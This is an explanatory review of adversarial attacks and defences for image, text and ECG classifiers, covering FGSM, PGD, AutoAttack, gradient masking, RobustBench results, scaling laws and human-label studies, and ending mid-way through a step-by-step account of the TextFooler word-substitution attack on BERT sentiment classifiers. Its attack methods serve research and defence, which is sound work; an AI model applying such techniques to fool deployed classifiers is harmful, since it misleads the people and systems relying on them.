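# Adversarial robustness of image, text and ECG classifiers

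## What an adversarial example is for pixels, words and heart signals

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It might sort photographs into "cat" and "truck", film reviews into "positive" and "negative", or heart recordings into "normal rhythm" and "atrial fibrillation". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although the correct label has not changed. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation.

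The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and two 2004 papers on fooling linear spam filters. Interest grew quickly after 2013, when Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently found that an attacker who can inspect a model can compute a damaging perturbation directly.

Adversarial examples also matter outside security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An adversary searches for it deliberately, so an attack gives an estimate of the worst case.

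Researchers define adversarial examples in different ways. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label, $c(x)$ for the correct one, and $x'$ for the altered input. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that some researchers require only that the prediction changes, $f(x') \neq f(x)$. Others require an error on the new input, $f(x') \neq c(x')$, or a prediction that differs from the original's correct label, $f(x') \neq c(x)$. These definitions are nearly equivalent for an accurate classifier and a tiny change. They differ when the alteration also changes the correct label, as changing one word in a sentence can. The definition used here therefore requires both $f(x') \neq c(x)$ and $c(x') = c(x)$.

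### What the classifier receives

A colour image of 32×32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at each of its 1,024 pixels. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1, so the smallest step is 1/255. A text is a sequence of words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, and the network looks up a vector of numbers for each one.

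An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as voltage over time, measured on the skin. Each lead is a view of that activity from a particular direction, and the standard hospital recording has twelve. According to *Deep Learning Applications in 12-lead Electrocardiogram and Echocardiogram* (Nakayama, Yagi and Goto, 2024), this recording usually lasts 10 seconds at 250 or 500 samples a second, so a network receives a table of 12 × 2,500 or 12 × 5,000 voltages. Smartwatches and small monitors record a single lead.

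Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of shapes. The P wave is a low bump that appears as the atria, the two upper chambers, activate. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike, about a tenth of a second wide, that appears as the ventricles, which pump blood out of the heart, activate. The ST segment follows and normally lies close to the baseline. The T wave then appears as the ventricles recover. A raised ST segment is one of the main signs of a heart attack. In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire chaotically, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals.

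Cardiologists read these traces on a grid with a standard scale of 10 mm per millivolt. A change of 0.1 mV is therefore 1 mm on paper, and 10 microvolts is a tenth of a millimetre. ECG research thus has a customary viewing size for judging whether a reader would notice a change, which image research lacks.

Ordinary ECG recordings also contain several common kinds of noise. Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace, mostly from breathing and movement. Mains hum is a regular ripple at 50 or 60 cycles a second from the power supply. Muscle noise is a fast, irregular signal from muscles other than the heart. Electrode motion, where a sensor shifts or the skin under it stretches, can produce abrupt bumps that resemble heartbeats and are hard to filter out without damaging the heart signal.

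These disturbances can help hide an attacker's changes, but only up to a point. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses public challenge data in which "noise" is one of the classes, containing 279 of the 8,528 recordings. If an attacker adds enough noise to a normal trace, the correct label may become "noise", in which case a classifier that gives that label has made no mistake.

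### Threat models and budgets

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of any claim of robustness, because no experiment could refute a claim that lacked one.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Often only some errors help the attacker. For example, a virus writer wants a detector to label the virus harmless and gains nothing if it flags a harmless file as a virus.

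A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters. A black-box attacker has no access to them but can usually submit inputs and see either the model's confidence scores or only its final label. NIST reports that recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build the perturbation on a substitute model and try it on the real one, which is called a transfer attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences in the white-box setting, following an old principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

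What the attacker can change is usually a matter of size. The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that the evaluation allows. For a perturbation $\delta$ with $n$ components, the two common measures are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single component. For $\delta = (0.01, -0.03, 0.02)$, the ℓ∞ norm is 0.03 and the ℓ2 norm is about 0.037.

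The choice between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms affects what an attacker may do. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual setting for small colour images, an attacker may change all 3,072 values, each by at most eight steps out of 255. Changing every value by that much gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.74 could instead take three values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Microvolts are the natural unit for ECGs, while researchers working with text more often count changed words or characters.

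Researchers disagree about how relevant such budgets are to real attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defences study "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern, since few real attackers must keep their changes tiny. Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly limited but defend it as well defined. They add that a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. That inference is convincing when the realistic attacker can do at least as much as the imagined one, but it is weaker when the attacker has to disturb an ECG through the air or the skin and cannot set each sample separately.

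### Counting failures

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attack only the inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with, which is a sensible convention, as the others were wrong already. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. With their convention, and a single untargeted attack, the two are linked:

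$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900. The attack's success rate is 50%, and the model's robust accuracy is 45%. A researcher who divided the 450 by all 1,000 inputs would report 45% success, and one who also counted the 100 original errors would report 55%. Because the same experiment can produce all three success rates, a reported rate is hard to use without its denominator.

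The threat model matters just as much. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against directly comparing success rates across different attacker abilities or goals. Robust accuracy also depends on the attacks the researcher thought to run, and a better attack can only lower it.

### Imperceptible, valid, natural

Papers often describe a perturbation as "small" without defining the word. It can mean that nobody can detect the change, that the change preserves the content, or that the resulting input merely looks unsuspicious. Gilmer and colleagues helped to separate these three meanings.

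Imperceptibility means that a stated observer, under stated viewing conditions, cannot tell that anyone altered the input. The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and the network GoogLeNet gave the picture a different label. A change that small would very plausibly go unnoticed. For larger changes, the only real evidence is a test in which people see both versions and try to pick the altered one, where guessing is right 50% of the time.

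An altered input is valid if a competent person would still give it the original label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a film review in which an automatic attack replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and "romantic ride" with "sappy motorbike". The classifier switched from positive to negative. A human reader might do the same, in which case the attack has not exposed an error.

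An edit can preserve a text's meaning but change its correct label, as replacing "why" with "wherefore" does when the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) describes a more direct check, which involves asking people to classify the original and altered texts. A significant drop in their accuracy suggests that many of the altered texts are invalid.

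Naturalness means that the input looks like one that arises without an attacker. When Han and colleagues applied a standard image attack to ECGs, it left square-edged steps in the trace that no heart produces. A cardiologist may well read the rhythm correctly and still notice that the trace looks wrong. To remove the steps, Han and colleagues smoothed the perturbation over neighbouring samples.

An attacker may need only one of these properties. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind visible changes as long as they can follow the fight.

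### Computing the perturbation

During training, a loss function $L$ measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label $y$, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss. A white-box attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The attacker chooses these adjustments using the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each input value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.

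The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Every value moves by exactly ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. The attacker discards the size of each slope because an ℓ∞ budget gives each value its own separate allowance, and there is no reason to leave any of it unspent. (Under an ℓ2 budget the values share one allowance, so the best single step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.)

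FGSM assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption and recomputes the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The attacker starts from the original input or a random point within the budget and takes a step of size $\alpha$, which is smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the result to the allowed region. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to that limit. For images, a further clip keeps every value between 0 and 1. The attacker repeats the step and projection a fixed number of times, often from several random starts, and keeps the most damaging result.

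PGD became a standard test because of an experiment by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For individual images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though isolated points with higher loss could exist.

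The same paper puts attack and defence into one formula,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The inner maximum is the attack. The outer minimum is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples that the training procedure generates along the way.

A failed PGD attack is, on its own, weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, a flaw known as gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for attacks designed for the particular defence.

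### Why many tiny changes add up

It is odd that changes too small to see should overturn a confident answer. The explanation offered by Goodfellow and colleagues starts with the simplest possible classifier, a linear score

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i ,$$

with one label for positive scores and another for negative ones. A perturbation changes the score by $\sum w_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, each term contributes at most $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the attacker reaches that maximum by matching the sign of every change to the sign of its weight. The largest possible shift is therefore

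$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| ,$$

or ε times the number of inputs times the mean size of a weight.

For a 32×32 colour image with a mean $|w|$ of 0.01, the $|w|$ values sum to 30.72. At ε = 8/255, the score can therefore move by about 0.96, with each input contributing about 0.0003 on average. If the score is the log-odds of a label, as in logistic regression, a shift of this size can lower the score from 0.5 to −0.46 and the label's probability from 62% to 39%.

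Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect, because most of the contributions cancel when each value moves by ε in a random direction. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller. This is why a classifier can classify a noisy photograph correctly but fail on a deliberately altered one that looks much cleaner.

Goodfellow's group tested the idea on a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and an ε of 0.25, which is quite visible, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They also found that training a neural network on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network without that training. Training on FGSM examples lowered this error rate to 17.9%.

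*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for a wide class of networks before training, vulnerability grows as the square root of the number of inputs $n$. This is slower than the formula seems to imply, because networks with more inputs start training with smaller weights, typically of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep the signals inside the network at a steady strength. The sizes of $n$ such weights add up to about $\sqrt{n}$. In the paper's experiments, this growth persisted after training, though strong regularisation (a penalty on steep gradients) weakened it.

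A 30-second ECG at 300 samples a second has 9,000 inputs, nearly three times as many as the small image. For the same ε relative to the signal, the possible shift would be nearly three times as large with equal weights, but is about 1.7 times as large with the correction.

There is some similar evidence from other signals. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked networks on 85 datasets and found that those trained on short series were harder to fool. The dataset with the shortest series, 24 values each, was the second hardest to attack. However, the datasets differ in many ways besides length.

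Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues controlled for that by shrinking the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and training 192 networks on them. The average change per pixel needed to fool a network on 90% of the images fell as the resolution rose. They do not settle on a cause. One family of theories attributes this to the geometry of high-dimensional data, but its assumptions did not hold for their image collections.

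Real networks may not be linear enough for this argument. Many divide the space of inputs into regions and follow a different straight-line rule in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an original and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network's behaviour is markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This refutes the strict form of the explanation, but a looser form probably still holds. The network's overall slope can change little along a path that crosses many boundaries, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the straight-line estimate accounted for most of the damage in their experiments.

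Text has no equivalent of raising a pixel's value from 120 to 121. The network turns each word into a vector, and an attacker can compute a gradient with respect to that vector, but a small step from the vector for "film" generally leads to a point that corresponds to no word. Attackers search through word substitutions instead. With ten candidate replacements for each word of a twenty-word sentence, there are 19,000 ways to change exactly two words, and the attacker needs only one that works. In an example from Morris and colleagues, changing "film" to "films" made BERT, a widely used language network, classify a negative review as positive.

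Anyone who compares the two versions can see every such change. Morris and colleagues observe that two different texts are never truly indistinguishable, so researchers have to evaluate a text attack on validity and naturalness, neither of which can be established by a word count.

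## Image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 benchmark

Most research on robust image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32×32 pixels, and the test set contains 10,000 of them.

Research groups used to test their defences with attacks they chose themselves, and many of the robustness figures they published were far too high. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced a public leaderboard with the same test for every model. The attacker has full access to the model and may change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255. The score is robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Other tracks use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The ImageNet budget is 4/255.

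For large networks, nobody can check every perturbation within the budget, so a leaderboard score only shows that four particular attacks failed.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein traced many inflated robustness figures to two weaknesses in how researchers used PGD, and then designed AutoAttack (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020).

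One weakness of the PGD attack was its fixed step size, which strongly affects the result and which each researcher had to guess. Auto-PGD instead starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget and checks progress at set intervals, the first after 22% of the iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. It can also halve the step size when an interval passes without a new best loss.

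PGD's other weakness was its loss function. A network produces one raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. If three classes have logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first is correct, the network gives it a probability of 87%, which leaves PGD a usable gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the network's decisions. But it brings the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD can't make progress and the model looks robust.

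Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 model, whose gradient was zero for almost every input value. Simply dividing its logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. They also proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

$z_y$ is the correct class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The loss becomes positive only when the network makes a mistake.

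AutoAttack first runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, then Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random square-shaped changes and checks how they affect the model's output scores, with up to 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on images that the previous attacks failed on, and an image counts toward the model's robust accuracy only if all four fail.

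Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. Smaller changes to the procedure also affect the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the images and left out the FAB attack, and it reports figures about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

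### Masked gradients and adaptive attacks

The inflated logits are an example of gradient masking. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists the usual causes: operations without a useful derivative, random operations, and gradients that vanish or explode.

An adaptive attack is designed to get around a particular defence. If the defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can run the real model forwards but use a smooth approximation of the rounding to compute the gradient. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

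Masking can also occur in networks with none of these obvious features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes classifiers with an added, fully differentiable denoising stage. They kept about 80–90% accuracy under a standard PGD attack, although they were completely breakable.

Croce and colleagues exclude models from the leaderboard if they have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. They argue that such designs mostly make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They admit that this could bias the leaderboard, since a good defence of an excluded kind would not appear. AutoAttack raises a warning when its result looks unreliable, and a separate column gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved for each model.

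Designing an adaptive attack takes skill, and surviving a weak one is little evidence of robustness. Croce and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and others, who broke several defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) therefore tests the attacks themselves. Its benchmark, AttackBench, pools the results of many attacks on the same model and measures how close each attack comes to the best of them at every perturbation size. This identifies weak attacks, but a future attack might still outperform all those tested.

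### From 44% to 75%

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy rose from 44% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 71% for the best model of 2023. The top score was about 66% in late 2020 and had risen by less than a point by March 2021. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) then reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

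Later that year, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised this to 75.28% without retraining the network. They inserted a filter before each activation function, the simple nonlinear step between a network's layers. When an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the filter replaces it with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the correct label, but an attacker can still exploit them. On ImageNet, the same method raised the record from 59.56% to 62.12%.

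Both records still stood when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in mid-2026. The leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, so the best verified figures available for 2025 and 2026 are also from 2024.

These results call for some caution. The MeanSparse filter has a gradient of zero wherever it replaces a value, which can mask gradients. Square Attack gives some protection against this because it doesn't use gradients, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is only 1.57 points, and an attack designed around the filter might remove part of it. The ImageNet test is also fairly small. It uses 5,000 images (*EasyRobust*, 2025), so a score of 62% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points either way.

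Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report a higher figure on CIFAR-10, 76.63%, for a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. Because the oscillators start in random states, they used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. They say their result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. They checked for masked gradients using black-box, transfer and other attacks, but randomized models have a poor record, so independent adaptive attacks would be valuable.

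### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than networks trained in the usual way. Bunzel measured the difference for all 186 models on four RobustBench tracks. The table gives the most robust model on each track. The last column gives the average drop in clean accuracy across all models on that track, relative to ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

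| Track and budget | Robust accuracy of top model | Clean accuracy of top model | Best ordinary model | Average loss, similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

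On CIFAR-10, an accuracy of 93.6% means about 13 times as many errors as 99.5%. Some of that difference comes from the architecture, which is why the last column is useful. That column is approximate, because Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 models he matched. With exact matches only, the average loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14 points.

The loss of clean accuracy is usually attributed to adversarial training forcing the network to give the same answer throughout a region around each training image, which makes the boundaries between classes more complicated. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) give evidence that this constraint is partly unnecessary. They weakened the training perturbations on images so close to a boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget was enough to fool the network. This hardly affected robustness, and a suitable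 reduction improved clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images did reduce robustness. The experiment used one fairly small network on CIFAR-10, but it suggests that better training could recover some of the lost accuracy.

### Scaling laws and a predicted plateau

Larger networks and more data have improved many kinds of AI system in a predictable way. Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether adversarial robustness follows the same pattern by training 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps in training and the use of synthetic images. The best robust accuracy was roughly proportional to computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise a score of 70% to only about 71.6%.

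Bartoldson and colleagues made a more detailed model of the same relationship. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. The images came from several generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

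where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is what would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. The fitted formula also predicted the results for two image generators that they had left out of the fitting.

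According to the formula, network and dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, so the previous record holder was too large for its training data. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million on more images. It reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher than the larger network. Training their 73.71% model took 500 million examples and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations (FLOPs).

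The prospects for further improvement are poor. Even with perfect synthetic images, $E$ stays well above zero and robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimate that reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end AI chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their record.

An extrapolation this long is fragile, because a small error in the fitted exponents would change the estimate enormously. All the networks were also WideResNets trained with one form of adversarial training. The estimate is therefore a good argument against simply scaling up that method, and Bartoldson and colleagues draw the same lesson, calling for more efficient algorithms and better architectures. The estimate is much weaker evidence about what a different method could achieve.

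### Do the attacked images keep their labels?

The plateau raised the question of whether some of the remaining errors were really errors. Croce and colleagues had adopted perturbation budgets that were supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack.

Three members of the research team labelled every attacked image and marked their confidence as high or low. GPT-4, a language model that can also interpret images, did the same task. The three people then labelled the original images. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images.

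Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 images, which the network had classified correctly. On that assumption, average human accuracy over the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, which is the source of the claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels. Their direct count of invalid images is lower, at 727, or 7.3% of the test set. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labellers chose its original class, or if one did so with high confidence.

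In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The attack had made these images look like another animal or vehicle. Most of the rest were too unclear to show any class.

After removing the invalid images, Bartoldson and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 79.49% for their network and an average accuracy of 96.46% for humans. The network still trails people by 17 points, so invalid images explain only a modest part of its failures.

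The study had only three labellers, and they knew its purpose. The published averages imply that they mislabelled about 36% of the attacked images and between 11% and 15% of the unaltered ones, so roughly a third of their mistakes on attacked images would probably have happened without the attack. This is unsurprising, as the network's clean accuracy shows that it also misclassified about 630 of these small photographs before any attack. The finding that some attacked images change class seems secure because the examples are easy to see, but establishing the exact share would require a larger study with independent participants.

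The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attack searched for the network's weaknesses and nobody ran a similar search against the human labellers.

### Images that mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues describe three earlier experiments showing that perturbations computed against neural networks can also affect human judgement. Elsayed and colleagues (2018) attacked networks that had not been adversarially trained and found that the resulting images fooled people, but only when they had limited time to look. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) used larger ImageNet photographs and perturbations within small ℓ2 budgets, which researchers often assume are nearly unnoticeable. Their images could mislead people even without time pressure, and did so more easily when the attacked network was robust. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) also found that people made errors on adversarial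 images with a higher resolution than CIFAR-10's.

An ordinary network reacts to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can fool it without drawing anything recognisable. Adversarial training removes much of that sensitivity, so an attacker who wants a robust network to classify a cat as a dog may have to add something that looks like a dog. This would explain why Bartoldson and colleagues found so many invalid images when they attacked the most robust network of its time.

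Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks see roughly as people do, using pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers. They used a program that generates realistic pictures and searched its settings for images that the two classifiers in a pair would confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". These were new pictures, not slightly altered photographs, so no norm budget applied. Sixty people recruited online chose between the two classes for 1,008 of the pictures, with ten judgements for each.

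Each of the four classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. People agreed with each other much more often, and a person's choice matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. The classifiers agreed with people no more often on pictures where all ten people gave the same answer.

The 50% figure is less striking than it sounds, because when two classifiers always disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them matches the human answer, so their average agreement has to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues respond that one classifier could still have matched the human answers much more often than its rivals. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier reached about 86% agreement, far more than any of the real classifiers.

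A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement. Adversarial training controls what a network does near its training photographs, but apparently allows quite different decision boundaries elsewhere.

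### Why a norm is only a stand-in for perception

A norm measures how much the pixel values change, not the pattern the changes make. Brightening every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 leaves the picture looking almost the same. An attack can instead raise some values and lower others by 8/255 to draw the outline of another animal. Both changes have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, but the second image may need a new label.

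A harmless change can also have a large norm. If a black-and-white checkerboard with squares one pixel wide moves sideways by one pixel, every value changes by the largest possible amount, about 32 times the CIFAR-10 budget, yet a person would see the same checkerboard. A norm budget therefore excludes many images whose class plainly hasn't changed, as well as allowing some whose class has. Croce and colleagues accept that harmless changes are excluded when they describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient.

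An evaluation might reasonably allow many other changes to an image. An attacker with a printed sticker can change a small patch of the scene as much as they like, so the natural budget is the patch's area. Budgets for rotations are set in degrees, and budgets for shifts in pixels. Researchers have also studied changes of colour, and distances that measure how far brightness moves across the picture instead of comparing it pixel by pixel. Each type of change needs its own validity check, because a rotation that leaves a photograph of a cat clear can turn a handwritten 6 into a 9.

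RobustBench has separate leaderboards for common corruptions such as blur, noise, fog and snow. These changes are plainly visible and are not chosen to fool a particular model. The score is the average accuracy over several types and strengths of corruption. It is a useful guide to how a camera system might cope with bad weather, but a model with a good average may still fail nearly always under some combination of conditions that only a deliberate search would find.

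Another approach is to learn a distance from human judgements. Typically, people see an original picture with two distorted versions and choose the one that looks closer to it. Researchers then adjust a distance, usually computed from the internal values of a neural network, until it predicts those choices. LPIPS is a widely used example. Learned distances handle small shifts and textures better than a norm does, but an attacker can look for images that the classifier gets wrong and the distance wrongly rates as close to the original. Researchers still have to ask people whether they would keep the original label, because a change that looks slight overall can remove the one detail that separates two classes.

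## Word substitution against sentiment classifiers

A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive or negative. An attacker replaces some words with others that should leave the sentiment unchanged, and succeeds if the classifier's label changes. Most experiments on these attacks use three English collections. IMDB contains film reviews averaging 215 words, Yelp contains business reviews averaging 152 words, and Rotten Tomatoes contains single sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 words.

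### Why attackers search

PGD doesn't carry over to text, because a step from a word's vector usually ends at a point that matches no word, and the attacker has to replace that point with the nearest real word. If the step is small, the nearest word is normally the original one, so the text doesn't change. A step long enough to reach a different word is unreliable, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the starting point.

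A white-box attacker can still use the gradient to guess which swaps are promising. If a word has vector $v$ and a possible replacement has vector $u$, the estimated change in the loss is

$$(u - v)\cdot \nabla_v L .$$

An attacker can rank every candidate substitution with a single gradient calculation. The ranking is only an estimate, so the attacker has to run the classifier on the new sentence to measure the actual effect.

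Attackers cannot try every combination of substitutions. If each word of a 20-word sentence can be left alone or replaced with one of 50 others, the sentence has $51^{20}$ versions, or about $10^{34}$. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than $10^{17}$ years. Attackers therefore use search methods that check only a tiny fraction of the versions, so a successful version may still exist when a search fails.

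Defences face the same difficulty. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) rejected adversarial training because a search at every training step would be far too slow. Some later defences train on the whole region between a word's vector and those of its synonyms. This makes gradient steps possible again, but most points in the region don't correspond to any real word.

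### TextFooler

The best-known word substitution attack is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for a black-box attacker who can see the model's confidence scores. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion flips the label, add the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by this total and leave out common ones such as "the" and "when".
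2. Take the highest-ranked word and collect up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a special set of word vectors, built so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.
3. Discard any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word.
4. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new sentence as too different from the original.
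5. If any surviving candidate flips the label, choose the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word.

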